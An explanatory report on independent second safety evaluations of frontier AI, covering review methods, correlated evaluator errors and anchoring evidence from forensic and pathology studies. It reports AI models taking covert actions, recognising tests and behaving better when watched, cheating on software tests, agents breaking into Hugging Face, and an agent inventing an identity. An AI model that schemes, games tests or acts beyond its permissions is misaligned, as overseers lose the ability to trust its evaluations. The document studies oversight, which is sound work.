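# Independent second safety evaluations of frontier AI, and access to the first assessment

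## What is a second safety evaluation of a frontier AI system?

A second safety evaluation is an assessment of an AI system by someone independent of whoever assessed it first. The first assessor is usually the company that built the system. Anthropic, OpenAI and their competitors test their own models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, decide whether the results are good enough, and publish an account of the tests and the decision. The first assessment is that decision and the evidence behind it. The second evaluator is an outsider who later examines the same model, or the same claim about it.

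Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so no model keeps the label for long. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) focused *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4 because it was Anthropic's most capable model when they started drafting. By the time they published the report in October 2025, Anthropic had newer models, which they could discuss only briefly.

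A safety evaluation tests whether a model could cause serious harm, whether it tends to behave badly, or whether its safeguards hold. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a fairly typical one. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an outside organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in models, built test scenarios and counted "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to its task. The rate of covert actions in OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4% after training meant to suppress them. OpenAI cautioned that the figures may partly reflect evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested.

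Evaluators also have to choose the model's settings. In its August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning setting, to capture what most users encounter, and capability assessments at the highest, to get an upper bound. Both choices are defensible, but an outside evaluator could reasonably have chosen differently.

Developers report their evaluations in several kinds of document. One is the system card, which accompanies a model and describes its tests and safeguards. In the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, Anthropic disclosed that the model recognised many of its alignment tests as tests and generally behaved unusually well after that. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* quotes the passage.

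In a risk report, the developer goes further and argues how much risk its models pose, and why. The pilot report by Bowman and colleagues covered sabotage, meaning autonomous actions by a misaligned model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. They judged that risk to be very low but not negligible. Anthropic now issues such reports periodically. The one for August 2026 was 186 pages long, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

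A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a technical report from an industry body of frontier developers, gives the example of a developer claiming that its model cannot meaningfully help anyone develop biological weapons. The safety case would set out that claim, the test results supporting it, the assumptions behind it and the conditions under which it holds. Bowman and colleagues avoided the term "safety case" because it might imply that Anthropic had met some predetermined level of risk, when they were only describing the level they saw. A reviewer can agree with every estimate in a risk report and still think the risk is too high to accept, whereas agreeing with a safety case means agreeing that the system is safe enough.

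### Who made the first assessment

The developer usually assesses a frontier AI system first, so the second evaluator deals with a company that knows far more about the model than any outsider and has a commercial stake in the result. The same is true when the evaluation concerns an accident. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described the company's own analysis of two incidents and said it was planning an independent review with METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models.

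The first evaluator is sometimes an outside group. In November 2026, METR published an analysis estimating that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic planned to release its own analysis in the following weeks. Although that analysis would come second, it would hardly be an independent second evaluation, because the company would be assessing itself. If a different research group checked METR's estimate against the same internal data, that group would be the second evaluator and METR the first.

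Government institutes also assess models. The UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and Anthropic all examined Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Transformer reports that all three found it markedly better than its predecessors at noticing when it was being tested. If Apollo had set out to check the institute's work, it would have been reviewing a government's assessment. The Frontier Model Forum identifies classified subjects as an area where outside testers may have data that developers lack, and a government assessor may be unable to share such data with a second evaluator.

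### Checking the work, or testing the model again

A second safety evaluation can be a confirmatory review or a fresh evaluation. In a confirmatory review, the evaluator checks whether the first assessor did the work properly and whether the evidence supports the conclusions. In a fresh evaluation, the evaluator applies their own methods to the model without using the first assessment.

The distinction follows the classification that the Frontier Model Forum published in August 2025, which sorts third-party assessments by function into confirmation, robustness and supplementation. The Forum was describing what its members did or were considering, and it stressed that no standards yet existed. The classification is useful, but it reflects only the perspective of those members, which are the companies being assessed.

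Confirmation, in the Forum's account, takes three forms:

- Replication testing means running the developer's tests again, ideally with identical prompts and scoring. Assessors rarely have the resources to repeat everything, so they tend to pick results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold.
- Methodology review leaves the tests unrun and examines their design. A reviewer might ask whether questions about pathogens measure the ability to make a weapon or just a good knowledge of microbiology.
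- Holistic review follows the reasoning from results to conclusion, looking for unstated assumptions and familiar errors, such as treating a failure to find danger as proof that there is none.

Replication and fresh evaluation both involve an outsider running tests on a model, but in replication the developer designed the tests. If a developer's biology test is a poor measure of danger, an assessor who repeats it perfectly will not get a better one.

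The Forum uses the term "robustness" for assessment by methods that differ from the developer's. It covers open-ended assessment, in which the assessor chooses what to test and how, and adversarial testing, in which the assessor tries to break the safeguards as an attacker would. The Forum would also let a developer's own staff perform open-ended assessments if they are sufficiently independent of the team that did the original work. That may be good practice within a company, but those staff are not a second evaluator from outside it.

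Supplementation means lending the developer expertise or capacity that it lacks, and the results become part of the first assessment. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI asked a panel of specialists to try their own biological scenarios on a version of the model that answers any request, and to score how much it would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. OpenAI then used the scores in its overall assessment for deployment, as it explains in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Although the specialists were outsiders, they supplied evidence for OpenAI's judgement and were not asked to review it.

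The same document shows why a developer might want a confirmatory review in one case and a fresh evaluation in another. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI wanted to know whether a malicious actor could retrain it to reach a dangerous level of biological or cyber ability. OpenAI did the retraining itself, at a scale that few organisations outside the major laboratories could match, and saw little sense in asking outsiders to repeat the experiment. Instead, it spent several weeks sharing its methods and results with them and collecting recommendations. It changed the retraining procedure in response and gave reasons for the suggestions it declined. For GPT-5, by contrast, outside groups ran their own tests, including METR's measure of how long a task a model can complete and a virology test from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio.

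Fresh evaluations can come from other AI developers as well as specialist evaluators. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models, and OpenAI published its half of the findings that August. A fresh evaluation can also cover whole companies rather than a single model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether the AI agents that companies used internally had the means, motive and opportunity to start running without human knowledge or permission. Like most real assessments, it was only partly fresh, combining METR's own tests with information from the companies and published system cards.

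### Two neighbouring things

A second evaluation examines a question that someone has already assessed. It is easy to confuse with a first outside test, because in both an independent body examines a developer's model. If a developer has never assessed a danger and an outside group tests for it, that group has made the first assessment, which nobody has yet checked. A related problem arises when an evaluator helped design the original tests. Apollo, for example, built scheming tests with OpenAI, so it could not afterwards serve as an independent check on those tests.

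A compliance review checks whether a developer did what is required by law or by its own safety framework, which is the company's policy on which model abilities call for which safeguards. A developer might run every test its framework prescribes and still be badly wrong about the danger because the tests were weak, or it might skip a required step and happen to be right. The Frontier Model Forum leaves regulatory compliance outside its classification, but it counts checking whether evaluations match a developer's internal requirements as part of confirmation. That check alone is a compliance review. A second evaluation also assesses whether the evidence supports the safety claim.

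### From informal pilots to embedded teams

Outsiders were testing frontier models well before the practice had a settled name. On 30 May 2024 METR's founder, Beth Barnes, posted *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* because some people thought METR was an auditor. She wrote that METR had not audited GPT-4 or Claude. It had run informal pilots and research collaborations under confidentiality agreements, with no formal expectation that the results would affect a decision to deploy. Its access was also not good enough for a proper evaluation. With GPT-4, the testers could not retrain the model and never had the final version. METR wanted formal arrangements but said it had none yet.

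The first published outside review of a developer's risk report appeared on 28 October 2025, when Anthropic released its pilot sabotage report together with an internal review and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR's *Featured Research*, a list of its publications, places a summary of its gpt-oss work before this review, but that work concerned the methods behind one release, while Anthropic's report was a complete argument about risk. Bowman and colleagues knew of no comparable document from another frontier developer.

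It was an almost purely confirmatory review. METR took the report's major claims one at a time and judged whether Anthropic had supplied adequate information, whether the reasoning was rigorous, and whether METR agreed. Both documents went through several revisions, and METR ultimately agreed that the risk was low. In May 2026, however, METR (2026) found that a section of another Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion.

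In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let in three outside researchers to investigate, two from METR and one from another nonprofit. They initially had two days on site and eventually had six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the first step of his plan was embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access to its internal systems, documents or staff. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same day to do likewise.

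Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October 2026. Six METR employees would work inside the company, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, which mentions no end date. METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the preceding year, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

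OpenAI followed on 16 November, signing agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo will send six people for four months. Apollo did not say when they would start, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Neither Mother Jones nor ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* gives a headcount or duration for the other three teams. It is doubtful whether all four are second evaluators. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to debug training runs, which looks much more like supplementation.

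"Embedded" describes only where evaluators sit. Someone still has to select the second evaluator, and in both of these cases the developer under assessment did so. Someone also has to decide whether the evaluator should check the developer's argument, test the model afresh, or do both, and in what order. The last decision is whether the evaluator should see the first assessment, and if so, when and how much of it. The evaluator has to read the developer's reasoning to find mistakes in it, but may find it hard to reach a different conclusion after reading the developer's too early.

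## How much can a second evaluation add to the first?

A second evaluation helps when the second evaluator catches a danger that the first assessor missed. That depends partly on the second evaluator's skill and partly on whether the two tend to misjudge the same systems. Even an excellent evaluator who shares the first assessor's blind spots will miss the same dangers.

Suppose the first assessor misses a dangerous system with probability p1 and the second evaluator with probability p2. Let ρ (the Greek letter rho) be the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely, and 1 if they always miss the same systems. The probability that both miss a danger is:

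p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1−p1)·p2(1−p2))

The product p1·p2 is the probability of a double miss when the errors are unrelated. The term after the plus sign is the covariance of the two errors, which is the extra probability of a double miss when they are correlated. By the definition of correlation, this covariance equals ρ times the product of the errors' standard deviations, which is the square root in the formula.

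### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose that 10% of systems are dangerous, and that an assessor calls a dangerous system safe 20% of the time and a safe one safe 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 systems, the assessor passes 20 of the 100 dangerous ones and 810 of the 900 safe ones. A system that passes therefore has a 20 in 830 chance of being dangerous, or about 2.4%. If a second evaluator has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first's, only 4 dangerous systems and 729 safe ones pass both evaluations, and the chance of danger falls to about 0.5%.

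| Who assesses | Dangerous systems missed, per 100 | Chance of danger after only "safe" verdicts | Safe systems that set off an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One assessor | 20 | 2.4% | 10% |
| Two, with independent errors | 4 | 0.5% | 19% |
| Two, with ρ = 0.5 | 12 | 1.5% | 14.5% |
| Two, but the second copies the first | 20 | 2.4% | 10% |

The row for ρ = 0.5 assumes that the two evaluators' mistakes are equally correlated for dangerous and safe systems. With that correlation, the second evaluator catches 8 of the 20 dangerous systems that the first missed, compared with 16 if their mistakes were uncorrelated. A second evaluator who copies the first verdict adds nothing, though a reader who sees two signatures might think there were two separate checks.

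The last column shows the drawback of adding a second evaluation. If either assessor can raise an alarm, two independent false-alarm rates of 10% combine to 1 − 0.9², or 19%, so a developer would hold back almost twice as many safe models. When the first assessor has said "safe" and the second says "dangerous", the chance of danger in this example rises from 2.4% to about 16%. That is a good reason to investigate, but the system is still safe in roughly five cases out of six.

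A second evaluator's independence from the first can matter more than its skill. If the first assessor misses 20% of dangerous systems, adding a second who misses 40%, but whose errors are unrelated to the first's, leaves 8% undetected. Adding one who misses only 20%, but whose errors have a correlation (ρ) of 0.5 with the first's, leaves 12% undetected.

These rates aren't known for real evaluators of frontier AI. Estimating ρ would take many systems that two evaluators had both judged and whose danger later became clear, and there are hardly any. The closest thing to a measurement concerns AI judges. An international network of government AI institutes has run three joint testing exercises since 2024. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third, in which two language models and human annotators read the same transcripts and judged whether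 AI agents had behaved safely in simulated tasks involving fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) took part, and its summary, *International joint testing exercise*, puts the two models' average disagreement with the humans at about 23% and 28%.

If the humans were right and the judges' errors were unrelated, both judges would be wrong in about 6% of cases. The averages alone are consistent with a shared error rate anywhere up to 23%. But both judges were more lenient than the humans in most languages, and both were stricter in Mandarin Chinese, so they probably erred together more often than they would by chance.

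### Why evaluators make the same mistakes

Evaluators often use the same tests. Public safety tests for AI agents were so scarce that Seah and colleagues took most of their tasks from seven existing collections, converting some from chatbot tests. Agents kept trying to use the real search syntax of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but one simulated GitHub search tool did not accept it. Anyone who reused the tool would reproduce the fault. UK AISI reports that in the exercise's cybersecurity tests, agents hit bugs in the test environment on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. The agents could still have solved those tasks by other routes, but the bugs may have lowered success rates. If so, a second evaluator using the same environment would also get rates that were too low.

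Weak elicitation is another common cause. Elicitation means bringing out a model's full ability, and it depends heavily on the harness, the software that gives a model its task and carries out its actions. In July 2026 OpenAI disputed an outside measurement of its model GPT-5.6 Sol on these grounds. The measurement used ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from ARC Prize in which the player has to work out the rules. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and cut off the oldest part of a long game. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the older material instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but it uses the same settings in its own products.

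In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, with two harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for preserving reasoning and condensing long conversations. The two best scores came at different levels of reasoning effort, but at the highest level the scores were still 62.7% and 98.6%.

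According to ARC Prize, the standard harness score compares models under equal conditions, while the other score shows what a model can do with its developer's tools. ARC-AGI-3 is not a safety test, but someone assessing dangerous abilities usually wants to know the upper limit of what a model can do. Two outside evaluators who both used the standard harness would have agreed on a score of about 63%, and both would have badly underestimated what Astra could do.

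Evaluators can also share a threat model, an account of how a system might cause harm. If everyone tests for help with biological weapons and nobody tests for some less obvious failure, a second clean result gives no evidence about that failure. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, OpenAI welcomed Anthropic's tests for whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior" because they went beyond the areas OpenAI had prioritised. Anthropic's researchers thought no single team could explore all the useful scenarios.

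Evaluation awareness can mislead any number of evaluators at once because it changes how the model behaves. It can make a model look worse as well as better. In one of Seah and colleagues' tasks, an agent invented an identity and applied for a US Social Security number with it, while describing this as an exercise. The team counted at least seven English-language cases in which an agent seemed to know its environment was simulated. A second evaluator would have to make the tests more realistic, since another unrealistic test could provoke the same behaviour.

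Finally, some facts come only from the developer. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR judged the model to be a low-risk improvement on earlier ones, with no risk-critical changes to its architecture or training incentives. An outsider can learn little about either without OpenAI's help. If the developer is mistaken about such a fact, both assessments will contain the mistake, even if the evaluators ran completely different tests.

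### Cases in which the second measurement differed

The institutes' first joint exercise, in November 2024, tested whether three competent teams would get the same answer. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes how American, British and Singaporean teams gave Llama-3.1 405B the same school mathematics problems. Their scores differed by more than five percentage points. The teams exchanged code and output logs, read the transcripts together, and found that they had set different limits on answer length and extracted the final answers differently. After the correction, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%.

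On a reading test, the British team scored the model at 73.3, the Singaporean team at 77.5 and the American team at 82.7. No team had made a mistake, but the Americans had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent more time improving their instructions. Their score is the most useful of the three for someone who wants to know how well the model can do.

The teams found the problem with the mathematics scores by comparing notes. Doing so also made them less independent, so their later agreement was weaker evidence than if they had reached it separately. They could still all be wrong about what the test measures.

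The second exercise, in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). In response to feedback from that round, the organisers of the third kept the AI judges' verdicts off the main annotation sheet so that they would not influence the human annotators. This was a precaution against anchoring, in which an earlier judgement influences a later one, an effect researchers have studied experimentally in other fields.

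The exchange between Anthropic and OpenAI was closer to a second safety evaluation, because each company had already tested its own models. Some results confirmed the first assessment. Anthropic found OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned as its own models overall, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more likely to help a simulated user do harm. OpenAI wrote that it had seen similar strength in its reasoning models internally.

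But o3's advantage depended on the testing method. The main results came from an AI auditor that held long conversations based on 250 prepared prompts. Anthropic also tried an auditor that chose its own lines of attack and made many short attempts, and o3 did no better than the Claude models in those tests. The two auditors also ran on different versions of Claude, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered.

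Each company had also developed its tests around its own models, which distorted the results in both directions. Anthropic ran many of its tests through a text-only harness that it had built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use mistakes in about 6% of the transcripts. In a separate test of covert sabotage, Claude models succeeded significantly more often than OpenAI's. Anthropic attributed most of the gap to the models' general competence in a set-up that discarded their hidden reasoning between turns, so the lower scores of OpenAI's models could give false reassurance about their ability to sabotage.

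One of OpenAI's tests was probably biased in Claude's favour, because OpenAI had developed the prompts by looking for weaknesses in its own models before replaying them to Claude, which did very well. In another test, OpenAI disguised each of 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways, and Claude scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. After reading many of the transcripts, OpenAI concluded that mistakes by the automatic grader explained most of the gap. For example, when a simulated landlord wanted help hiding his prejudice against certain tenants, Claude Opus 4 replied with a list of lawful selection criteria, and the grader marked the reply as a failure.

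METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 produced three very different results from a single set of runs. METR was measuring the model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. The model cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had evaluated, as R&D World reports, so the result depended on how to score the cheating:

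| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR (2026) did not consider any of these figures robust. It also had only five tasks of 16 hours or more, out of 228, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. METR still concluded that the model was not far above the state of the art, based partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Part of the outside judgement therefore relied on the developer's own measurements, and that part would be wrong if the measurements were wrong.

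### Real disagreement and difference of method

A second evaluator who counted GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating as success could have reported a time horizon more than twenty times METR's usual figure. The difference would come from the scoring, since both evaluators could agree on everything the model did. It is also a mistake to compare figures from different methods as if the method were the same. The Next Web admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage put Astra's 99.9% next to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had played with the standard harness.

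Evaluators can tell the two apart by exchanging settings, code and transcripts, and then changing one thing at a time. In the third joint exercise, this showed that a limit on tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) was not what held one model back on hard cybersecurity tasks. The model had used up its entire allowance on about 81% of the tasks it failed, which looked like weak elicitation, but Seah and colleagues found that its success rate was almost the same with 5 million tokens as with 2.5 million.

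Some discrepancies are only reporting errors. UK AISI writes in its summary that Model F became less accurate as testers raised the temperature (which makes a model's output more random), while Model E was largely unaffected. In the full report, Model E became less accurate and Model F was largely unaffected. A confirmatory reviewer could catch this without running any tests.

Evaluators really disagree if they accept the same evidence and still reach different conclusions. In the third exercise, annotators who read the same transcript sometimes differed over whether the agent had done harm, for example over whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. More test runs would not settle that, because the annotators disagreed about what counts as safe. Evaluators can also agree on the results but dispute the conclusion drawn from them, as METR did with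 part of Anthropic's risk report in May 2026.

Common standards would make such disagreements easier to identify. The Frontier Model Forum says that without them assessors' results are hard to compare, and the institutes' network has completed its first guidance for outside evaluators. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers model settings, scoring criteria, elicitation and record-keeping. But if every evaluator used the same tests and harness, they would make the same errors more often, and a second "safe" verdict would add less to the first. It would be better to standardise how evaluators record and report their methods, and to let the second evaluator choose different methods.

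## Does seeing the first assessment bias the second assessor?

Using different methods protects a second evaluator from the first assessor's technical mistakes. But an evaluator who has read that a model is safe may still search less hard for danger, or take an ambiguous result as reassuring. Researchers have measured this anchoring in fields where experts routinely check each other's work and their answers can later be marked right or wrong. The clearest results come from experiments on fingerprint examiners and pathologists, so they apply to AI evaluators only by analogy.

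### The Mayfield fingerprint

After the Madrid train bombings of 11 March 2004, Spanish police sent the FBI images of a fingerprint from a plastic bag. An FBI examiner named Green searched a huge database for similar prints and decided that this one belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Portland, Oregon. John Massey, a retired examiner working on contract, knew Green's conclusion when he verified the match, as did the head of the unit, Wieners, who reviewed it and agreed.

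On 13 April the Spanish police reported that they disagreed. Two days later the FBI's laboratory told its counterterrorism colleagues that it was "absolutely confident". The authorities arrested Mayfield on 6 May and secretly held him for two weeks, until the Spanish police matched the print to an Algerian man (Ryan, 2006, *FBI Problems Led to Wrongful Terror Arrest*). By then Kenneth Moses, an expert the court had appointed to check the identification independently, had also agreed with the FBI.

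Two official reviews disagreed on whether knowing Green's conclusion had misled the later examiners. A panel of seven outside experts met at the laboratory for two days that June and called the later examinations "tainted". The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General (2006), in its *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification*, did not find enough evidence to conclude that they were. Massey had declined an interview and left no notes, but he did not depend on Green for work or promotion, and he had insisted on seeing Mayfield's original inked prints. Wieners admitted that his high regard for the other two had biased him, but he had only reviewed their results and had not carried out a full examination. The Inspector General also gave weight to the same mistake by Moses, who had no FBI colleagues to please.

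The argument from Moses is weaker than it looks because, although he was independent of the FBI, he knew its answer. He later told a forensic conference that, on finding eight matching details, "my mind shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". His error proves that an examiner can go wrong without pressure from colleagues, but we can't infer from it what he would have concluded if he had examined the prints without knowing the FBI's answer.

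The clearest evidence of bias concerns Green himself, who read details of Mayfield's clear print into the blurred one. Fingerprint examiners look for details such as a ridge that ends or splits in two, and Green had charted 15 that the two prints seemed to share. Once the true source was known, the Inspector General could check them, and five did not exist. Green had entered seven details for the database search before he saw Mayfield's print, and none of those five was among them. Six of the 15 were among the seven, and he had at first classified three of those six correctly. After looking at Mayfield's print he reclassified four, which left only one of the six correct.

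### Experiments with fingerprint examiners

Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013) describe forensic examiners' judgements as "biasable", since examiners often know the details of the crime and feel pressure from detectives. Dror had already tested this with Charlton and Péron in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (2006), using the Mayfield case to mislead examiners. They recruited five examiners with an average of 17 years' experience. For each, they found a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match about five years earlier in a real criminal case. Two other experts confirmed that all five pairs matched.

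A colleague then gave each examiner a pair they had previously matched, said it was the one the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case, and told them to ignore that background. The examiners had agreed to be tested at some point in the coming year but did not know this was the test. Only one still called the pair a match. Three declared a definite non-match, and one said there was too little information to decide.

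The experiment had only five examiners and no control group, and examiners sometimes contradict themselves without any prompting. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, retested 72 examiners after about seven months and found that they repeated 89.1% of their identifications. At that rate, the chance that at least four of five examiners would change their minds is less than one in a thousand, so the story about Madrid almost certainly had an effect. But the story was a far stronger hint than an ordinary first opinion, because anyone who believed it had good reason to doubt the match.

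Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009) studied the verification stage itself and got a different result. In *Testing for potential contextual bias effects during the verification stage of the ACE-V methodology*, they split examiners into three groups. One, the control group, saw no earlier opinion. Another read a report that prompted a conclusion, and the third received conclusions and case details from an internationally recognised expert who pretended that the case was his own. The two groups that saw a conclusion made significantly fewer errors than the control group. They also gave fewer definite answers, so the earlier opinion seems to have made them cautious. In a similar experiment, laypeople did tend to give a wrong answer when prompted with one.

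The largest test of verification, *Miami-Dade Research Study for the Reliability of the ACE-V Process* (Pacheco, Cerchiai and Stoiloff, 2014), is hard to interpret. It recruited 109 examiners and later asked some of them to verify other participants' identifications.

| What the verifier saw | Correct identifications accepted | Wrong identifications accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One earlier conclusion | 487 of 517 (94%) | 0 of 15 |
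| Two earlier conclusions | 178 of 244 (73%) | 3 of 85 |

The three accepted errors look like anchoring, but 15 cases are too few to show that a single earlier conclusion was any safer. The drop from 94% to 73% is the opposite of what anchoring predicts, and may have occurred because the two conditions used different prints. The errors may also have been unusually easy to catch, because 35 of the 42 wrong identifications in the study looked like clerical slips, such as writing down the left index finger instead of the right.

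Even so, these verifiers knew the first conclusion and still failed to endorse about 6% of correct identifications. In the Mayfield investigation, by contrast, Wieners told the Inspector General that he had not had to settle a single dispute between an examiner and a verifier since becoming unit chief in 2001, although the unit had made thousands of identifications. If verifiers had been judging the prints independently, some disputes should have reached him, unless the FBI's first examiners were very cautious or colleagues settled their differences informally.

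### What a blind second examiner would catch

In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues gave each of 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744. The examiners worked separately, so the researchers could calculate how often a second examiner would have repeated the first one's mistake.

Examiners wrongly declared a match in six of 4,083 comparisons of prints from different people, and no two examiners made the same error. On one of the six pairs, 1 of 30 examiners declared a match and 24 ruled it out. A blind second examiner would very probably have caught all six errors.

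Examiners made the opposite mistake far more often. In 7.5% of comparisons of prints from the same finger, they said the prints came from different fingers, and 85% of examiners did this at least once. These errors clustered on certain distorted prints. Ulery and colleagues put the error rate at 5.3% when they counted every matching pair shown to an examiner, including those with prints too poor to compare. If errors were unrelated, two examiners would both miss the same match about 0.3% of the time, but Ulery and colleagues estimated 0.85%. In the formula for correlated errors, this gives a ρ of about 0.11. A blind second examiner would therefore repeat roughly one in six of the first examiner's misses and catch the rest.

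In the Mayfield case, by contrast, four experts agreed on the same wrong match. The three who came after Green knew his conclusion, which may be part of the reason. But the two men's prints were also unusually similar. The Inspector General counted up to ten details that lined up in both, and found no published example of prints from different people that shared more than eight or nine in sequence. One case can't show how much each factor contributed to the error.

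### Second opinions on skin biopsies

Pathologists who examine moles and melanomas under a microscope often disagree, and their patients often ask for second opinions. *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (Elmore and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial with specialists in diagnosing skin samples. Each specialist read 18 of the trial's 90 samples, then read the same 18 again a year or more later. According to MDedge's *Second opinions on melanocytic lesions swayed when first opinion is known*, 149 specialists took part.

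In the second round, the researchers showed readers another doctor's diagnosis for a random selection of the samples and told them that none was available for the rest. The diagnosis shown was always either more or less severe than the reader's own first-round diagnosis, according to UCLA Health. A more severe opinion made readers 52% more likely to raise their diagnosis, and milder opinions lowered diagnoses in a similar way, according to The Medical Republic's *Should doctors be blinded to first opinions?* Readers who had described themselves as "not at all influenced" by earlier diagnoses changed theirs about as much as the others did. The researchers concluded that anyone who wants an independent diagnosis should not show the second reader the first one, according to Medical Xpress' *Prior diagnoses influence dermatopathologists' interpretations* (2022).

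This is the best evidence that a first opinion changes the second, because it comes from random assignment, but it is a poor guide to how much harm that does in practice. The diagnosis shown always differed from the reader's own, so a reader who had been right the first time always saw a wrong one. Real first opinions are often right, and then the same influence improves the second opinion.

A companion study, *Histopathological diagnosis of cutaneous melanocytic lesions* (Kerr, Longton and colleagues, 2022), used real first opinions and found that seeing them made almost no difference to accuracy. It used 100 biopsies spread evenly over five classes, from harmless moles to invasive melanoma, and compared single readers with groups of three. In some groups, all three readers worked without seeing the others' diagnoses, while in others each reader saw the earlier ones. The group's diagnosis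 was the one most readers chose, or the middle one if all three differed. The researchers compared this with the consensus of three leading specialists.

| | One reader | Three blind readers | Three readers in sequence, each seeing earlier diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct class | 65.3% | 69.2% | 69.9% |
| All three agree | – | 49.9% | 59.8% |
| All three agree, when the result is wrong | – | 19.0% | 29.9% |
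| All three differ | – | 9.4% | 4.6% |

Based on the first and third rows together, the blind groups would be unanimous and wrong in about 6 cases out of 100, and the groups whose readers saw earlier diagnoses in about 9. Showing readers the earlier diagnoses made their groups no less accurate, but it made their agreement less informative. Third readers were also more confident when they agreed with both earlier readers, by about half a point on a six-point scale. For one biopsy in the most dangerous class, 7 of the 16 groups whose readers saw earlier diagnoses reached a result at least two classes too mild, and two of those 7 were unanimous.

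Kerr and colleagues did not assign readers at random to the blind and sequential groups. The blind readings came from 74 specialists in an earlier study, and the sequential ones from 151 others. The cases were also harder than those in ordinary practice, and the readers lacked the notes and test results they would normally have.

Blinding also can't make a hard case easy, and a second assessor will usually fail on a problem that most experts fail on. *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* (2019) compared ways of combining opinions on 240 lesions. Results were best when specialists were used at every stage and every lesion got a second opinion, but no strategy did much to reduce disagreement over early melanomas.

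### Why arbitration depends on disagreement

Breast screening programmes often have two radiologists read every mammogram, and some send disputed ones to a third reader or a panel, a step called arbitration. Kerr and colleagues note that radiologists had already compared double reading with and without sight of the first result, but the team knew of no such research in pathology.

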